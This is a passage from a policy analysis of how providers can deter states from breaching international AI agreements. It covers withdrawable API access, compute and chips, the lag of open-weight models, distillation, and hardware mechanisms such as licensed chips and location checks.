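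The same difference matters for AI. A state that wants foreign compute only until it has trained its own AI model resembles the country building factories, and the threat of withdrawal will fail once the training is finished. But the threat keeps its force against a state that needs the provider's machines every day to run its hospitals and tax offices, which resembles the country with uncertain harvests. Eaton and colleagues mention another model, in which a tenant who refuses to pay rent has to leave the land behind and cannot rent again. Metered compute is like that land, because the recipient can keep what it has produced with the machines but not the machines themselves.

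Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, objected that even a country that will always have bad years doesn't need loans to get through them if it can save and buy insurance abroad. As Aguiar and Amador explain, a country that has borrowed up to its limit can stop repaying its lenders and use the same money to pay for insurance in advance. The insurer takes no risk of default, because the country never owes it anything.

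Suppose a country's income alternates predictably between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in the following good year, so it can spend 100 in bad years and 99 in good ones. One good year, instead of repaying, it deposits the 21 in a foreign bank at 5 per cent interest. It still spends 99 that year, but in the next bad year it withdraws 22.05 and spends 102.05. It can repeat this indefinitely without borrowing again. Because losing access to credit leaves the country no worse off, the threat of that loss could not have made it repay.

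A recipient of AI access can prepare for a breach. It can save the model's outputs and use them for distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first. It can also use metered compute to train a model and download the weights, or buy chips while the provider will still sell them. Eaton and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending. A country that expects trouble may build up foreign reserves to pay for trade after a default, and if the lender waits too long to act, its penalty may lose much of its effect.

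Even a small stock can make a breach profitable. In the earlier example, the recipient would gain $10 million from a breach but had an even chance of losing $24 million, so its expected loss was $12 million. Suppose it first stores enough to replace the provider's service fully for one year. If cut off, it would lose nothing in that first year, so its total loss would fall to $19.2 million and its expected loss to $9.6 million. The breach would then be profitable if the stock cost less than $0.4 million, the difference between the gain and the expected loss.

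Economists have several replies to Bulow and Rogoff. Lenders might seize savings that the country holds abroad. Eaton and Gersovitz had already pointed out that a defaulting government might have to keep its reserves in gold, which earns no interest. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, object that Bulow and Rogoff assume the country's new financial partner will keep its promises. If nobody can enforce those promises, the country has to worry that the partner will keep the money. In their model, the original lenders also give the country a reason to cheat any newcomer that deals with it, so newcomers who expect this stay away.

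These replies help a provider against rival suppliers but do little about what a recipient has stored at home. A second company that offers API access to a state in breach has to keep supplying it, and other members may be able to discourage the company from doing so. A state with a model on its own computers does not depend on anyone else to keep supplying it. The model is like gold in the state's own vault, except that the state can use the model while gold lies idle.

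The history of government debt suggests that the loss of future credit is a real but unreliable penalty. Eaton and Gersovitz reproduce figures showing that at the end of 1935, after several years of depression, Latin American governments were in default on the interest for 77 per cent of the dollar loans that Americans held. They also report that North Korea could no longer borrow after it failed to settle a later default. Kletzer and Wright cite historical research which found that lending to governments was very profitable overall, and that most defaults led to renegotiation instead of a permanent break. This evidence does not separate the fear of losing credit from other reasons to repay, such as the risk of disrupted trade.

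### The last years of an agreement

Revocable benefits also become weaker deterrents as a fixed end date approaches. In the earlier example, access stopped deterring a breach once only eight years of supply were left.

Now suppose that only three years of access remain after the breach. The recipient would lose $6 million in each of them. In today's money, that is

4.80 + 3.84 + 3.07 = $11.7 million.

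If the recipient has an even chance of being cut off, its expected loss is $5.9 million. It gains by breaking the agreement, even though it values the access as much as ever and the provider is just as vigilant.

To deter the breach at this stage, the provider would need at least an 85 per cent chance of detecting it and ending access. Alternatively, it could raise the value of the access from $10 million a year to more than $14 million. Both become harder the following year, when only two years of access remain.

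A transfer promised for the end of the agreement could give the recipient a reason to comply until then. Suppose the provider promises to hand over something worth $26 million in the year after access ends, as long as it has detected no breach. With three years of access left, the possible loss of this transfer raises the recipient's expected loss from a breach by $5.3 million, to $11.2 million. Even in the final year, when the recipient has no further access to lose, the expected loss is $10.4 million.

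This works because the transfer has not yet taken place. A provider that had supplied the same thing at the start would have spent as much and deterred nothing. However, a provider with no further dealings to protect may prefer to keep the $26 million, so the recipient would want someone else to hold it. After the transfer, the recipient can do as it likes. If the members want a restriction to last another ten years, they need to offer something for that period.

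### When a lasting benefit is the better payment

An irrevocable transfer also has an advantage for the recipient, who need not fear losing it. With a discount factor of 0.8, future access worth $10 million a year is worth $40 million today if the recipient is sure it will continue. If the recipient sees a one in ten chance each year that the provider will end it permanently without cause, the same access is worth only about $26 million. A model that the recipient values at $40 million and runs on its own computers keeps that value even if the recipient distrusts the provider. A provider may therefore get more in return for an irrevocable transfer than for access that costs the same to supply.

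This security matters most when the recipient gives up something it cannot recover. Imagine a state that dismantles a data centre worth $100 million in exchange for access worth $20 million a year. With the same discount factor and access starting immediately, the two are equal in value. But if the provider ends access after two years, the state has received only $36 million in present value and no longer has the data centre. Asking for $100 million in cash would have been safer. The provider could also demand new concessions in return for continued access, and the state could no longer respond by keeping its data centre.

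An irrevocable transfer is a fair exchange for a concession that the recipient can't reverse. The provider loses little by giving up the power to withdraw the benefit, because it would need that power only to deter the recipient from going back on the deal.

The order still matters because one side could receive its part and then refuse to deliver what it owes. Dividing the exchange into stages reduces this risk. The state could dismantle a tenth of the data centre at a time and receive $10 million after each stage, so it never has more than $10 million at stake. The parties also don't have to act at the same time. Lockwood and Thomas show that when payoffs rise linearly up to a target, patient players lose almost nothing by taking turns.

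Few concessions are completely irreversible. A state that has dismantled a data centre can build another, and a country that has disarmed can rearm at great expense. Lockwood and Thomas's basic results still hold if reversal is possible but very costly, so the choice between revocable access and an irrevocable transfer should depend on the cost of reversal. If rebuilding the data centre would cost $100 million and the state would gain $30 million by having it again, the provider can safely make an irrevocable transfer. If second-hand chips cut the cost to $20 million, rebuilding would be profitable, so the provider would still need a benefit it could withhold.

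A promise not to train a certain kind of model is much easier to reverse. A state that keeps its chips and researchers can break that promise at any time. A provider that hands over the whole benefit at the start, in exchange for ten years of restraint, has nothing left to withhold if the state resumes training in the second year.

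## How quickly do ageing, substitutes and copying reduce what withdrawal costs?

In the running example, access is always worth $10 million a year to the recipient and the best substitute $4 million. In AI, neither figure is likely to stay fixed for long. Rival suppliers offer better substitutes, and a recipient can copy part of what a service gives it, so a cut-off costs it less. Ageing has the opposite effect, because a recipient that already holds a model or a shipment of chips falls behind when the provider stops sending new ones.

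### How fast a transfer ages

How much it hurts a recipient to lose later versions of a model depends on how quickly its old copy loses value.

Suppose a recipient holds a copy of the newest model and receives each new version as it appears, and the copy and updates are together worth $10 million a year. If the provider detects a breach, it stops sending updates, and the copy loses a fixed share of its value every year. When the copy is worth less than $4 million a year, the recipient switches to the substitute. As before, the discount factor is 0.8, the chance of a cut-off is one in two, and the recipient would gain $10 million from the breach. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

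| What the provider withdraws | What the recipient has in the first year afterwards | Total loss in today's money | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, when an old copy loses 15% of its value a year | 8.5 | 16.6 | 8.3 |
| Updates, when an old copy loses 30% a year | 7.0 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Updates, when an old copy loses 50% a year | 5.0 | 23.2 | 11.6 |
| API access, with no copy | 4.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |

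Withholding updates is almost as heavy a penalty as ending API access if models age quickly, but it does not deter the breach if they age slowly. Free models have recently caught up with the best closed ones in less than a year, so the lower rows of the table are probably more accurate.

How quickly a recipient's copy of a model loses value depends largely on what the recipient uses it for. A tax office whose model already reads forms correctly gains little from a better one, so its copy loses little value as newer models appear. A ministry that defends networks against attackers who use the newest models badly needs updates.

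Chips age more slowly than models. According to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year and energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent. At those rates, computing power that costs $10 million today will cost $3.4 million in three years, and new chips will do 2.7 times as much work for the same electricity. A state that can't buy them will pay more than its rivals for the same work, but its old chips will still run. Withholding new chips therefore harms a state slowly, unless it needs more computing power at once.

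Better software can keep making a recipient's chips more useful even as they fall behind newer ones. The same index found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, a leading model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Cheaper hardware would explain only about a halving, so most of the fall must have come from more efficient models and competition. In August 2025, a study summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

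Know-how can disappear when people stop using it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied nuclear weapons designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully write down, such as judging how far to trust a computer simulation. They learn it by working with others who have it.

The early bomb programmes suggest that copying can be slow even with detailed knowledge of a design. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, yet Britain, which began work on its own in 1947, did not test it until 1952. The laboratory at Los Alamos had needed little more than two years. Shortages of plutonium and money explain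 part of the difference, so the comparison is only suggestive. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and experienced designers trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work.

A provider that has trained a recipient's researchers can still stop renting them the machines they practise on. Skills specific to very large training runs would probably fade first, since researchers could use them in few other places. Skills in adapting and running models would last longer, because anyone can practise on free models.

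AI methods also spread without any formal transfer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team with limited public information nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months. If a provider discloses a training method in confidence, the method may become common knowledge before the provider has any reason to punish the recipient.

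### How far behind the free substitutes are

For a state that loses API access, the outside option will often be an open-weight model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, using an index that combines scores from many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

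The four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results, and it counted an open model as level if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of these re-estimates. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap was six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. A separate analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

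The gap also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with older closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In September, Epoch had found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

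Taken together, these studies put the lag at somewhere between four and ten months. They do not show that it is steadily shrinking.

The number of months by which open models trail closed ones does not directly show how much money the lag is worth. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of model ability, the same as GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones permanently catching up. In some tests the difference is very large. When the British and American governments' AI institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on cyberattacks in July, it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models (Shen,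 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Many users do not need the best model. The delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to an open Chinese model and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks, according to 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), a Chinese-language account of *Financial Times* reporting. A DoorDash co-founder said the mixture cost less and worked much better than the American model alone. The start-up Lindy switched entirely from Anthropic's tools to a DeepSeek model, which its founder said had saved millions of dollars.

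Suppose the recipient in the running example divides its work similarly, getting $6 million a year from routine work that a free model could do equally well and $4 million from hard tasks that the free model cannot do at all. Its outside option is worth $6 million a year instead of $4 million. A cut-off costs it $4 million a year, or $16 million in today's money, so with an even chance of being cut off its expected loss is $8 million. It would gain $10 million from the breach, so the threat no longer deters it, even though access is worth as much as before and the provider is just as likely to detect a breach and act on it.

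The recipient may also expect its substitutes to improve. Let s be the share by which the advantage of the provider's model over the substitute shrinks each year. The condition for deterrence becomes

p(v − u)d/(1 − d(1 − s)) > G.

With the original figures, the two sides are equal when s is 5 per cent. A recipient that expects the provider's advantage to shrink faster than that has a reason to break the agreement now, even though the substitute is still worth only $4 million a year. Expected progress by rivals weakens the threat of withdrawal in the same way as doubt about whether the agreement will last, and the provider can offset it only by staying ahead of them.

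### Who already uses Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had opened the investigation in April, according to the accompanying notice, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The report found that both start-ups and very large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

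IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies that the committees examined. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These are selected examples, so they show that large firms can rely on open Chinese models but not how common this is.

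Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A developer in that position has no service to cut off. A state that switched to a Chinese model on the same terms after losing API access would have a substitute that neither its old provider nor the Chinese developer could withdraw.

The two chairs, by contrast, warn that dependence on Chinese models will be hard to undo. They compare Chinese AI with Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They also say that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, the best alternative available to an American provider's recipients will improve more slowly.

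### How hard it is to switch

The committees' evidence suggests that the time needed to switch models differs greatly between uses. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a state gains influence over a trading partner from its power to interrupt the trade. That influence is greater if the partner gains a lot from the trade and would face a long and painful adjustment without it. It also grows when businesses and regions in the partner country come to depend on the trade and press their government to stay on good terms with the supplier.

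Hirschman's main example was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Either government could have stopped the trade, but Germany could have replaced its trading partner far more easily. A large AI provider would have a similar advantage over a small recipient.

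Withdrawal can still deter a breach when a good substitute exists, if switching to it takes long enough. In the case where the substitute is worth $6 million a year, suppose the recipient needs six months to install it and has nothing to use in the meantime. It loses $7 million in the first year and $4 million in each later year. Its expected loss rises from $8 million to $9.2 million, which is still less than its $10 million gain from the breach. If switching takes a full year, the expected loss is $10.4 million, which is more than the gain, so the recipient complies.

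This extra deterrence is easy to lose. A recipient that plans a breach can install the substitute first, and one that fears an unfair cut-off has the same reason to prepare. This fear may also lead states to invest in new suppliers, as it did when Europe turned to home-grown models in 2026. A supplier that wants to keep its power therefore has reason to make switching difficult. The House report cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence.

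A substitute also has to be available in sufficient quantity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked computing capacity. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, other companies can run it on their own machines, but a state still has to find and pay for those machines. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 had the graphics chips that AI models run on. A state without such chips can run small models on ordinary servers, but it will probably have to rent foreign machines for large ones.

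A state that already owns suitable chips can download a large open model and run it domestically. Giving a recipient chips therefore weakens the threat to end its API access.

The price of substitutes also affects how much members lose when access is withdrawn. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, a long run cost about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with an open model from DeepSeek, at the developers' advertised prices, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Members that lose free access would have to start paying prices like these, but members that lose only a discount may find a cheap substitute nearly as good a bargain, and so have little to lose.

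### What a recipient can copy from a service

A recipient distils a provider's model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. The recipient's model acquires some of the abilities shown in those answers, though it does not contain the original weights.

Distillation became a political dispute in 2026. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, published in February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to the House select committee the same month. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee reported that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers harvesting the outputs of American models to reproduce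 their abilities. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction.

People disagree about how much of that progress comes from distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation closes the last and most expensive part of the gap but does not explain the whole Chinese lead in open models. It also credits Chinese developers' strong researchers, substantial computing power and good base models. American companies and politicians who want tighter controls have a reason to stress copying, while Chinese developers have a reason to play it down.

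Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much ability distillation transfers. Some of its evidence comes from smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Size is the number of weights a model uses for each word or piece of a word.

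| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student came close to its teacher in mathematics but was 9 percentage points behind in science, and the smaller students were further behind. The table does not isolate the effect of distillation, because the Qwen models already had some ability before DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs. Three tests also cannot show how well a model would do every task a government might give it.

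Epoch concludes from this and other evidence, which it calls patchy, that distillation could cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of broad ability several times over. It doubts that the saving is as large as tenfold, which is roughly the gap in computing power between some Chinese developers and the leading American companies. If the saving were fivefold, a training run that would otherwise cost $78 million, the estimate for GPT-4, would cost about $16 million.

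Copying a model by training another on its answers takes little data. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A member state's officials would receive 4 billion tokens in four days of ordinary use if they sent a million requests a day and the answers averaged 1,000 tokens. Answers to routine letters would teach a model much less than worked solutions to hard problems, but a provider could hardly prevent copying by limiting the volume of use alone.

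Distillation has other limits. A model trained on another's answers may do well on the tests its developer chose but badly elsewhere. It may also need further training by trial and error, which requires more computing power and special software. The provider can keep its best models for itself or a few chosen customers. A distilled model also ages like any other copy, and once access ends, its developer can't train it on answers from the provider's newer models.

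Even so, a copy that ages quickly can make a breach worthwhile. Suppose the substitute is again worth $4 million a year to the recipient, but before the breach the recipient distils a model worth $9 million in the first year after a cut-off, $7 million in the second and $5 million in the third. From the fourth year it uses the substitute. Its expected loss falls from $12 million to $8.8 million, so the breach is profitable if the copy costs less than about $1.2 million to make. A real copy might cost far more, and a recipient that had to pay $16 million for one would not make it just to reduce this loss.

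Contracts offer limited protection against copying. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that AI companies probably do not own their models' outputs and may be unable to enforce terms that forbid customers to train competing models. By then, companies had closed some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. The terms also bind only those who accept them, so if a customer publishes a model's answers, a third party can train on them without breaching a contract.

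An agreement between states could fill part of this gap by making unauthorised distillation a breach in itself. The recipient would then be responsible for unauthorised distillation by the companies and ministries that use its access. But the agreement would not bind non-members. A non-member could train a model on the same outputs and publish it, and the recipient could then download it.

The programs and discoveries a recipient makes with the provider's model vary in how long they stay useful. A list of security flaws loses its value as users install fixes, a program needs maintenance, and a new drug may be useful for decades. Staff who have learned to build services on one model can usually build them on another, so the skills they gain under the agreement also help the recipient leave it sooner.

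### Which benefits keep their force longest

The threat to withdraw metered compute probably stays strong longest against a recipient that needs it every day, because there are few other large suppliers. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States holds about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. The threat is much weaker if China will rent out what an American provider withdraws. Gomes also points out that the price of running finished models has fallen much faster than the cost of training new ones, so a state that can run a free model cheaply may still depend on others to train its own.

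The leverage from API access weakens quickly for routine work but lasts for the hardest tasks, as long as the provider stays ahead. Each new release restores some of the leverage lost to substitutes and copying. A provider can also make access more valuable without giving up control. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) suggest developing services that reversibly support more uses, for example by letting customers adapt a model while its weights stay with the developer.

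Withholding updates to transferred weights can be almost as strong a penalty as cutting off API access once free models have overtaken the old copy. But the provider can use this penalty only after giving up control of the weights. Stopping deliveries of new chips takes longer to have an effect, because the recipient can use its existing chips for years. Training and disclosed methods are the weakest basis for a penalty, because the recipient keeps most of the benefit and can maintain it by practising elsewhere.

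## Can weights and chips be handed over and still be switched off?

A provider that has handed over model weights can withhold updates, but it no longer controls the weights. Engineers have proposed several ways to keep control, so that a chip or model in the recipient's own data centre stops working when the provider withdraws consent. If these methods worked, providers could revoke transfers that are now irrevocable.

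| Technique | Who holds the switch | What happens when the holder uses it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Whoever holds the key that signs licences | The chips stop or slow down when the current licence runs out | Idle chips, and any models or results already produced on them |
| Location checks | Nobody | Nothing, because a check shows only where a chip may be | Everything |
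| Encrypted weights in protected hardware | Whoever releases the decryption key | The model stops when the key expires | Working chips and a file it cannot read |
| A model that needs permission for each use | The model's owner | The model gives poor answers or none | Working chips and saved answers |
| A licensed operator in the recipient's country | The operator, as long as the host government lets it act | The operator closes accounts and deletes the weights | Saved outputs, and the data centre if it owns it |
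| Leased machines | The machines' owner | The owner ends the lease and asks for them back | The machines, if it refuses to return them |

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its holder has hidden or disconnected from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes chips that stop by themselves unless they keep receiving licences. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. Renewal takes four steps:

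1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authoriser, which could be the provider or an international body.
2. If the authoriser agrees to renew, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops doing its part of the work.

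Each licence is valid for only one random number, so the owner cannot use it twice. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The authoriser can switch off the chips by not signing new licences.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The estimate comes from a paper design, not a working chip.

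The length of a licence determines how long a recipient can keep using the machines after a breach. Petrie suggests a period of days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection. In the running example, a breach became profitable once the recipient could replace the provider's service for a year, and a one-year licence would give it that year. A one-week licence would preserve almost all the provider's leverage, but the recipient's hospitals could lose their machines within a week if it weren't renewed.

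*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run at reduced capacity, rather than stopping altogether, once a licence expires. This would allow the small, graduated penalties that Schelling recommended. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a treaty body could issue the licences and set a quota of calculations for each one. The treaty body could then halt large training runs on chips that members had already received.

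Before Petrie's design, two 2024 reports, the Center for New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* and one from the RAND Corporation, examined controls built into chips, largely with US export rules in mind. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argues that updating the firmware, the software stored on a chip, could add licensing to some existing chips within a year. The chips would have to reject unauthorised firmware and block a return to older versions without the lock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that the H100's protection against such a return is secure enough, so new chips might be necessary. New chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones, so a provider could lock its future deliveries far more firmly than its past ones.

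A chip lock also has no effect on models that the recipient has already trained on licensed chips and moved to other machines.

### Location checks

Chip makers could introduce location checks sooner. Each advanced AI chip holds a unique secret key that it can use to prove its identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its key. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Servers in several places can narrow the area down.

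Developers have tried a rudimentary version on H100 chips, and Nvidia is building its own, starting with its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same study by Brass and Aarne as they do, but gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. Either sum is small for a large chip maker.

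The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would not detect a theft during shipping. An owner can also delay the replies to obscure where the chip is, or use an unusually fast private cable to make the chip seem closer to a server than it is. An attacker who took over one of the servers could falsify the measurements.

Even a perfect location check would not stop a chip from working. In the condition for deterrence, it can raise p, the chance that the provider detects a breach and acts on it, but it does not change what the recipient loses. It also detects only breaches that involve moving chips, so a state that trained a forbidden model in its own registered data centre would pass every check.

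Inspectors can count chips in person, but an owner may deceive them. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, inspectors saw dummy servers with copied serial numbers instead of the real ones. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking for randomly chosen chips. The owner would have to send each one to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two, which would be difficult if the chip were in another country.

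### Weights that run only in protected hardware

A provider can lock the model instead of the chips by encrypting the weights before sending them. The recipient's machine starts in a protected mode and produces a signed report that identifies the chip and the software it is running. If the report satisfies the key holder, it sends a decryption key that only that chip can use. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, runs the model and releases only the answers. If the software discards the key every day, the recipient has to request it again each day, and the key holder can refuse after a breach.

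This arrangement leaves the recipient's other work unaffected, since its chips can still run any model it obtains elsewhere. Gomes sees protected hardware as an alternative to both uncontrolled release and reliance on foreign clouds, but lists older machines and checking very large numbers of chips as unsolved problems.

A more ambitious design would control both the chip and the work it does. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call it FlexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A separate "guarantee processor" would check the AI chip's work against agreed rules and block anything that broke them, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider both adding these parts to existing chips and building them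 into new ones. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because the rules would apply wherever the chip was.

### A lock inside the model

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML* ("open-access, monetizable and loyal"), tried to build the lock into the model itself, so that it would not depend on special chips. A user would hold the whole model but need the owner's permission for every question. To get it, the user sends the owner a coded summary of the question, which need not reveal the question itself. The owner returns a token valid only for that question, and the model gives a good answer only if the token matches the question.

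A simple check at the start of the program would fail, because a user who has the program can find and delete it. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check into the model's calculations so that removing it would be as hard as training a new model. They prove this is possible if programmers can scramble such models with a very strong technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. They expect a full solution to take years of research.

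They also prove that no such scheme is perfectly secure against a user with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, since the answers eventually reveal how the model behaves. Under their assumptions, a user can copy the model to within an average squared error of ε with a number of answers proportional to

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the model and δ is the chance that the copy is less accurate than that. By this formula, halving the error takes about four times as many answers. An owner could slow this form of distillation by rationing tokens, but that would also ration honest use.

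OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects unauthorised use but does not prevent it. The owner trains secret responses into the model, and can later recognise a copy by asking the questions that trigger them. A user who is caught faces a financial penalty, such as losing a deposit. The researchers call this "next-day security". In an AI agreement, OML 1.0 would let the supplier detect a breach and collect a deposit, but the recipient could go on running the model.

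### Operators and machines in the recipient's country

A provider can avoid much of this cryptography by using an operator it trusts. A licensed organisation that hosts the model in the recipient's country can end the service in minutes, as long as it acts before the host government seizes the data centre. Encrypting the weights and keeping the key abroad would reduce this risk, because after a seizure the government could run the model only until the key expired, unless its engineers extracted the weights first.

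A lease gives the provider a legal claim to the machines, but a state already breaking an international agreement may not return them. The provider could then refuse to repair them, but that penalty would take effect very slowly. Staff at one American computing centre replaced only about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, nearly 98 per cent of the chips would still be working after five years. Cables, power supplies and cooling equipment also fail, but the recipient can probably buy those elsewhere.

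For this reason, where the machines are located matters more than who owns them. A provider that rents out metered compute from its own territory can close the account without anyone's help. To shut off machines it leases to a data centre abroad, it needs either the host government's cooperation or a lock such as a renewable licence.

### What US law would require

No US law yet requires exported AI chips to have a remote off switch, and the bill closest to passing, the Chip Security Act, would not require one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved it in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a way to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted exported data-centre chips.

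Location checks and periodic audits of the site would qualify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, which would give an owner time to move evidence. An American company could also confirm at intervals that it still controls, operates and repairs the chips. A provider that ran its own machines in a member state could do this without new technology.

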